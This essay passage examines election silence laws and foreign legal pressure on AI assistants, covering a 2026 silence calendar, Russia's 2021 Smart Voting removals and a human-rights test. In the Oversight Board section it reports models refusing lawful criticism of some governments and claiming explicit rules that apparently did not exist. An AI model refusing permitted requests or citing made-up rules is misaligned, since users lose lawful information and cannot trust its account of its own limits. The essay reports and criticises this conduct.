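The 2026 election calendar shows how much a policy of applying the strictest rule everywhere would restrict AI assistants. The table covers elections for president or parliament in countries with a national silence period. It leaves out referendums, local elections, rules that cover only broadcasters, and countries whose rules are hard to establish. Where descriptions of a silence period allow two readings, the table uses the shorter one, so the total is a minimum.

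| Month | Silent dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| January | 17–18 (Portugal) | 2 |
| February | 7–8 (Portugal, Thailand, Japan) | 2 |
| March | 4–5 (Nepal), 14–15 (Republic of the Congo), 21–22 (Slovenia) | 6 |
| April | 11–13 (Peru), 18–19 (Bulgaria) | 5 |
| May | 23–24 (Cyprus), 29–30 (Malta) | 4 |
| June | 6–7 (Armenia) | 2 |
| July | None | 0 |
| August | 22–23 (Kazakhstan) | 2 |
| September | 18–20 (Russia) | 3 |
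| October | 3–4 (Bosnia and Herzegovina), 23–25 (Serbia, Bulgaria), 26–27 (Israel), 31 (Bulgaria) | 8 |
| November | 1 (Bulgaria), 7 (New Zealand) | 2 |
| December | 25–27 (Serbia) | 3 |
| **Total** | | **39** |

If an assistant applied every country's campaign silence worldwide, users everywhere would face restrictions on at least 39 days of the year, more than one day in ten. Seven of those days fell in the eleven days before the US midterms of 3 November. An American deciding how to vote on the last weekend would have faced restrictions because of Bulgaria's presidential election.

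Italy's 15-day polling ban applied before its March referendum and its May municipal elections, and South Korea had a polling blackout before its local elections in June. Including these three bans would bring the total to 72 days, about one day in five.

Brazil's ban on voting advice applies all year, so if the strictest national rule were applied worldwide, no user in any country would ever get a voting recommendation.

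### When neither rule is stricter

A provider can comply with both Brazilian and American law by never recommending a candidate, but this denies lawful advice to American users who want it. The head of Brazil's electoral court, Cármen Lúcia, warned in January that chatbots could lead to the "contamination" of the October vote, The Star reported, and the court then banned them from recommending candidates. No American law requires an assistant to recommend one.

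Applying the strictest rule everywhere doesn't always work for rules on fairness. In the last two weeks of a French presidential campaign, broadcasters must give candidates equal time, while British broadcasters give weight to electoral support. If an assistant divided 600 words equally among the twelve candidates who stood in France in 2022, each would get 50. If it divided them in proportion to first-round votes, Emmanuel Macron would get 167 and Nathalie Arthaud about three. Neither method is stricter, so the provider can't choose between them on that basis.

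These rules bind broadcasters, not assistants, so a provider can still choose one method worldwide. If France and Britain extended their rules to assistants, only an overlay could satisfy both.

### American objections to foreign rules

American voters rarely know which governments have influenced the answers they get from AI assistants. In *How Governments Worldwide Are Shaping What AI Can Say About Politics*, Calvet-Bademunt (2026) argues that foreign governments may shape what Americans read because many technology companies apply the same policies worldwide. He and his colleagues examined 12 countries and regions with legal experts and found that governments often control AI answers through existing laws, such as those on national security or anti-state propaganda, rather than new AI laws.

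US officials have objected to this kind of spillover. In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, warned Alphabet, Microsoft and other technology companies by letter that censoring Americans to satisfy a foreign government could count as an unfair or deceptive practice. He was concerned that companies might do so just to simplify compliance. The strictest-rule design applies foreign restrictions to Americans for that reason.

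In July 2025 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Alexandre de Moraes, the Brazilian judge who had ordered the block on X, and accused him of suppressing free expression. It lifted the sanctions that December. Although they did not punish any company for obeying him, they were a warning to American providers that complying with foreign orders can lead to a dispute in the United States.

*Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) describes a newer FTC proposal as a response to the agency's concern that AI companies secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. A notice that names the foreign rule behind a restriction would help a provider here, because the restriction would not be secret.

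The legal threat may be weaker than the political one. The First Amendment restrains the American government, so a user can't invoke it against OpenAI for following Brazilian rules. It might also protect OpenAI from the FTC, if courts treat a chatbot's answers as speech. FIRE, an American free-speech group, has argued for that protection in court. FIRE also describes how officials pressured a company over a chatbot's unflattering ranking of Donald Trump without filing a lawsuit. So a provider can face complaints about a ranking in the United States too, though for quite different reasons than in Brazil.

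An overlay resolves most of the American objection, because it doesn't change how the assistant answers Americans' questions about American elections. But it leaves open whether the assistant should follow the foreign rule at all.

### Smart Voting in Russia, September 2021

Associates of Alexei Navalny, the jailed Russian opposition leader, built an app called Smart Voting to stop his supporters from splitting their votes. Users entered an address, and the app named the candidate most likely to beat the ruling party, United Russia, in that district. It mostly recommended Communists, according to *Apple and Google’s removal of opposition voting app in Russia draws ire* (Meyer, 2021). A Telegram bot, an automated account users can message, gave the same advice. Brazil's electoral court now forbids chatbots to give vote recommendations on request, as this bot did.

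The Russian authorities used several laws against "Smart Vote". In March 2021 they gave election commissions the power to have illegal campaign material blocked online without a court decision, according to ODIHR, the OSCE's election-monitoring office. On 9 June a Moscow court declared Navalny's foundation extremist. A wool manufacturer that owned the trademark "Smart Vote" then sued, and a court barred Google and the Russian search engine Yandex from showing the phrase to users in Russia, according to Meduza's *We know this stuff is complicated* (2021).

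Access Now's *Not good enough* reports that Russian authorities ordered Apple and Google to remove the Navalny Smart Voting app on 2 September and temporarily blocked some of Google's internet services on 8 September. It also reports that bailiffs visited Google's Moscow office and that a senior member of parliament said the companies' staff could face criminal charges. The Washington Post later reported that agents had gone to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow and given her 24 hours to take down the app or go to prison (iMore's *Apple pulled Navalny Smart Voting app after Russian FSB agent visit*). An Apple representative received similar threats, according to Fox Business' *Russian agents threaten Google, Apple representatives with prison time*.

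Both companies removed the app on 17 September, the first of three days of voting. Google then restricted YouTube videos and Google Docs that listed the recommended candidates. Apple told the app's creators that apps must comply with "all legal requirements in any location where you make them available", as quoted in Good Authority's *The Kremlin forced U.S. tech firms to shut down an app* (2021).

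#### Telegram cites election silence

That evening Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, said the service would restrict bots involved in campaigning from midnight, out of respect for election silence. "We consider this practice to be legitimate," he wrote. He posted this at 11:56 p.m., according to Meduza's *Citing Russia’s ‘election silence,’ in a blow to Navalny’s Smart Vote initiative* (2021). The Smart Voting bot then stopped working, though Telegram later restored it.

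On paper, this resembles what a careful provider should do. Telegram identified a silence rule, announced that it would follow it and switched off recommendations at a stated time. But Meduza's *The freest platform on the Web* (2021) points out several problems:

- The first voting day had begun in Russia's far east at 3 p.m. Moscow time on 16 September, 33 hours before Telegram acted.
- Telegram disabled the bot for users everywhere, while Apple and Google removed the app only in Russia.
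- It left imitations of Smart Voting online, including one launched by the local office of a spoiler party.
- Pro-government channels kept campaigning, and the Moscow mayor's list of endorsed candidates stayed up.

It is unclear whether Russian law still required silence. The silence period used to begin the day before the vote. According to Russian Election Monitor's *19 times* (2021), which draws on the independent observers' movement Golos, an April 2021 law banned campaigning on every day of a multi-day vote but no longer on the day before. ODIHR understood the new rules to have abolished the silence period altogether when voting lasted more than one day, in which case Telegram enforced a rule that no longer existed.

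Durov may have had another reason for blocking the bot. The Moscow Times' *Telegram Messenger Blocks Navalny Bot During Russian Election* (2021) reports that he said he was following Apple and Google, whose app stores Telegram depends on. If so, he cited election silence mainly because it sounded respectable.

Removing the genuine app and bot also left voters who were looking for the opposition's recommendation more exposed to false ones. DFRLab's *Navalny’s “Smart Voting” election campaign undermined by fake apps and Telegram channels* (2021) documents imitations that appeared during the campaign. United Russia kept its two-thirds majority, though nobody can say how much the removals contributed.

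The single policy and the strictest rule would have blocked the recommendation anyway, and an overlay would have done the same once someone entered Russia's silence period in the calendar. A provider also needs a way to decide which rules belong in the calendar.

### Restrictions without an order

No public case appears to show a government using election silence to stop an AI assistant from answering questions about the opposition. The closest recent evidence concerns political criticism in general and suggests that assistants can restrict such criticism without a government order.

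In July 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, published a study of ten large language models. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) describes a risk that products built on these models spread governments' limits on criticism. The researchers made seven kinds of request on behalf of a user in Australia, including requests for a critical pamphlet and for reasons to join a protest. According to teiss' *Oversight Board finds top AI models less likely to criticize repressive regimes*, the models refused 34% of requests about places that actively punish such criticism and 14% of requests about other places.

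Claude would write a pamphlet criticizing Donald Trump or King Charles III, but not one criticizing Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader (ABC News, *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech*, 2026). An Australian can lawfully criticize all five, so for these requests the assistant came close to applying the strictest country's rule everywhere.

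The cause is uncertain. The models may have learned the pattern from their training data, or the companies may have weighed the legal risks. The Oversight Board found that when models advised against protesting, they often cited danger to the user. That warning makes sense in Bangkok but makes little sense in Brisbane. Some models also claimed to be following explicit rules that, as far as the board could tell, did not exist.

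The study used requests in English and did not test election questions. Other researchers found that ChatGPT's answers can depend on the language of the question. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, it answered that people generally don't consider it one, but when asked in Chinese, it answered that this depends on the definition. A provider's answers can therefore reflect a foreign law that it did not deliberately follow, which is a good reason to include criticism of governments in its tests. The Oversight Board's *An Export We Don't Want* asks companies to disclose when legal restrictions or government pressure have probably influenced an answer.

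### The human-rights test

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined, protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. A government may limit it only if the limit meets every part of a test:

1. *Legal basis.* A law sets out the limit clearly enough for people to know what it forbids.
2. *Legitimate aim.* The limit protects other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals.
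3. *Necessity and proportion.* The limit is needed for that aim, no milder measure would do, and the harm to speech is not excessive.

The table applies the test to three kinds of rule as they would affect an assistant.

| | One-day campaign silence | Two-week polling ban | Ban on criticizing the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Clear for parties, often unclear for assistants | Usually clear | Often vague |
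| Legitimate aim | Voters' free choice | Protection from faulty late polls | None |
| Necessity | Plausible for a day | Doubtful, since pollsters could disclose their methods instead | None |
| Proportion | Acceptable if it covers only urging a vote | Probably excessive | Excessive |
| Result | Passes if narrow | Probably fails | Fails |

A one-day campaign silence is acceptable partly because it is short. The standards collected by the Carter Center, which observes elections, allow a silence of one or two days and call for effective and consistent enforcement.

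The weakest part of the case for campaign silence is the claim that it is necessary. ACE Project's *News Blackouts* calls a blackout meaningless once voters have the internet or foreign television. That is an overstatement, but doubt about whether silence is necessary is a good argument against extending the rule to neutral comparisons.

A reasonable silence period can also fail the test because of how officials punish a breach. In Bosnia's 1998 election, a television station broadcast interviews with two political leaders during the 24-hour blackout, and an appeals body struck nine of their party's candidates off the list. The ACE Project notes that even the commission enforcing the blackout thought most countries would consider the penalty draconian.

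The polling ban is harder to judge. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, accepts that a state may restrict polls immediately before a vote. In *Kim Jong-Cheol v. Republic of Korea* (2005), it found no violation when South Korea fined a journalist under a 23-day ban. It called that period unusually long but did not rule on its length, because the journalist had published within the last seven days. Italy's 15-day ban falls between those seven days and South Korea's 23. Researchers have found little effect from ordinary polls, so the part of Italy's ban that comes before the final week is hard to justify.

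A ban on criticizing the government fails the treaty's test even if parliament passed it properly and every citizen understands it, because protecting rulers from criticism is not among the treaty's legitimate aims. Voters most need to hear such criticism during an election.

The best way to judge Telegram's decision is by how the Russian authorities used the law. The rule had no legal basis if ODIHR was right. If Golos was right, the rule existed, but opposition bots stopped while pro-government channels carried on. A rule enforced against only one side can't be necessary to protect every voter's free choice. A provider would miss this if it read only the text of a silence law, so it also has to look at whom the law has been enforced against in the past.

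### Comply, judge or withdraw

One possible policy is to **obey all valid local law**. A company can argue that parliaments and courts make election law and that companies should follow it. This policy gives every government the same answer and keeps employees out of prison. Sarkis Darbinyan, a Russian internet lawyer quoted in Meduza's *Corporate de-escalation* (2021), called it "very unwise" to expect companies to become human-rights organizations. In Russia, refusing to comply could have brought fines, slower connections and the loss of Apple Pay and Google Pay.

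But a government that controls parliament and the courts also controls which laws and orders are valid. The Russian authorities could cite a law, an extremism ruling and even a trademark order. A company that always obeys valid law lets such a government decide which candidates its assistant may discuss.

**Obeying only laws that pass the test.** Human Rights Watch (2021) accepted that Apple and Google were worried about their staff, but insisted that companies have a responsibility to respect rights and that the two owed users an explanation. Google had also committed to the principles of the Global Network Initiative, a group that includes companies and human-rights organizations. Under those principles, as quoted by Good Authority, companies should honor human rights "to the greatest extent possible" when local law conflicts with them.

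The best objection is that nobody gave companies such as OpenAI the authority to judge election laws. Italians elected the parliament responsible for their polling ban, and Italian courts can review the ban. A company may also apply the test in its own interest, failing laws it dislikes and passing those of its largest markets.

The usual reply is that the company took the test from a treaty that Italy, Brazil, Russia and the United States have all joined. This argument is weaker for Singapore and Saudi Arabia, which have not joined, although a company can still state which standards it will apply to its own conduct. Applying the test also requires some judgment, because someone at Telegram had to decide that a bot counted as campaigning and the mayor's list did not.

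A provider doesn't have to openly defy a rule that fails the test. Even if Italy's polling ban probably goes too far, a provider can withhold the figures in Italy, explain why and challenge the rule in court, because the loss to voters is limited and Italian judges are independent. A provider has much stronger reason to refuse when a rule protects the government from criticism, when officials enforce it against only one side, or when an order extends to users abroad. In those cases, courts may offer no remedy before the vote, or none at all.

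Having staff in a country makes it harder for a provider to refuse government orders. Human Rights Watch warned in 2021 about "hostage-taking" laws that require companies to appoint local representatives. Such a requirement can also be legitimate, as when Brazil wanted someone at X to answer its courts. A provider should therefore decide before an election which orders it will refuse, and make sure that no local employee is able to carry out a removal order.

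A provider that cannot obey a law in good conscience, and cannot safely refuse to, can stop answering election questions in that country. This avoids helping one side, provided that it also stops answering questions about the government's candidates, and keeps its employees out of danger.

The objection to withdrawing a service is that the government may have wanted it gone. Removing Smart Voting from the app stores was a withdrawal, and it hurt the opposition because the ruling party could still reach voters through television. Leaving the country entirely does even more harm. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their assistants in Russia, so they don't have to decide what to tell Russian voters during an election. Voters without a VPN are left with domestic assistants from companies such as Yandex and Sberbank, which are much less able to refuse an order from the Kremlin.
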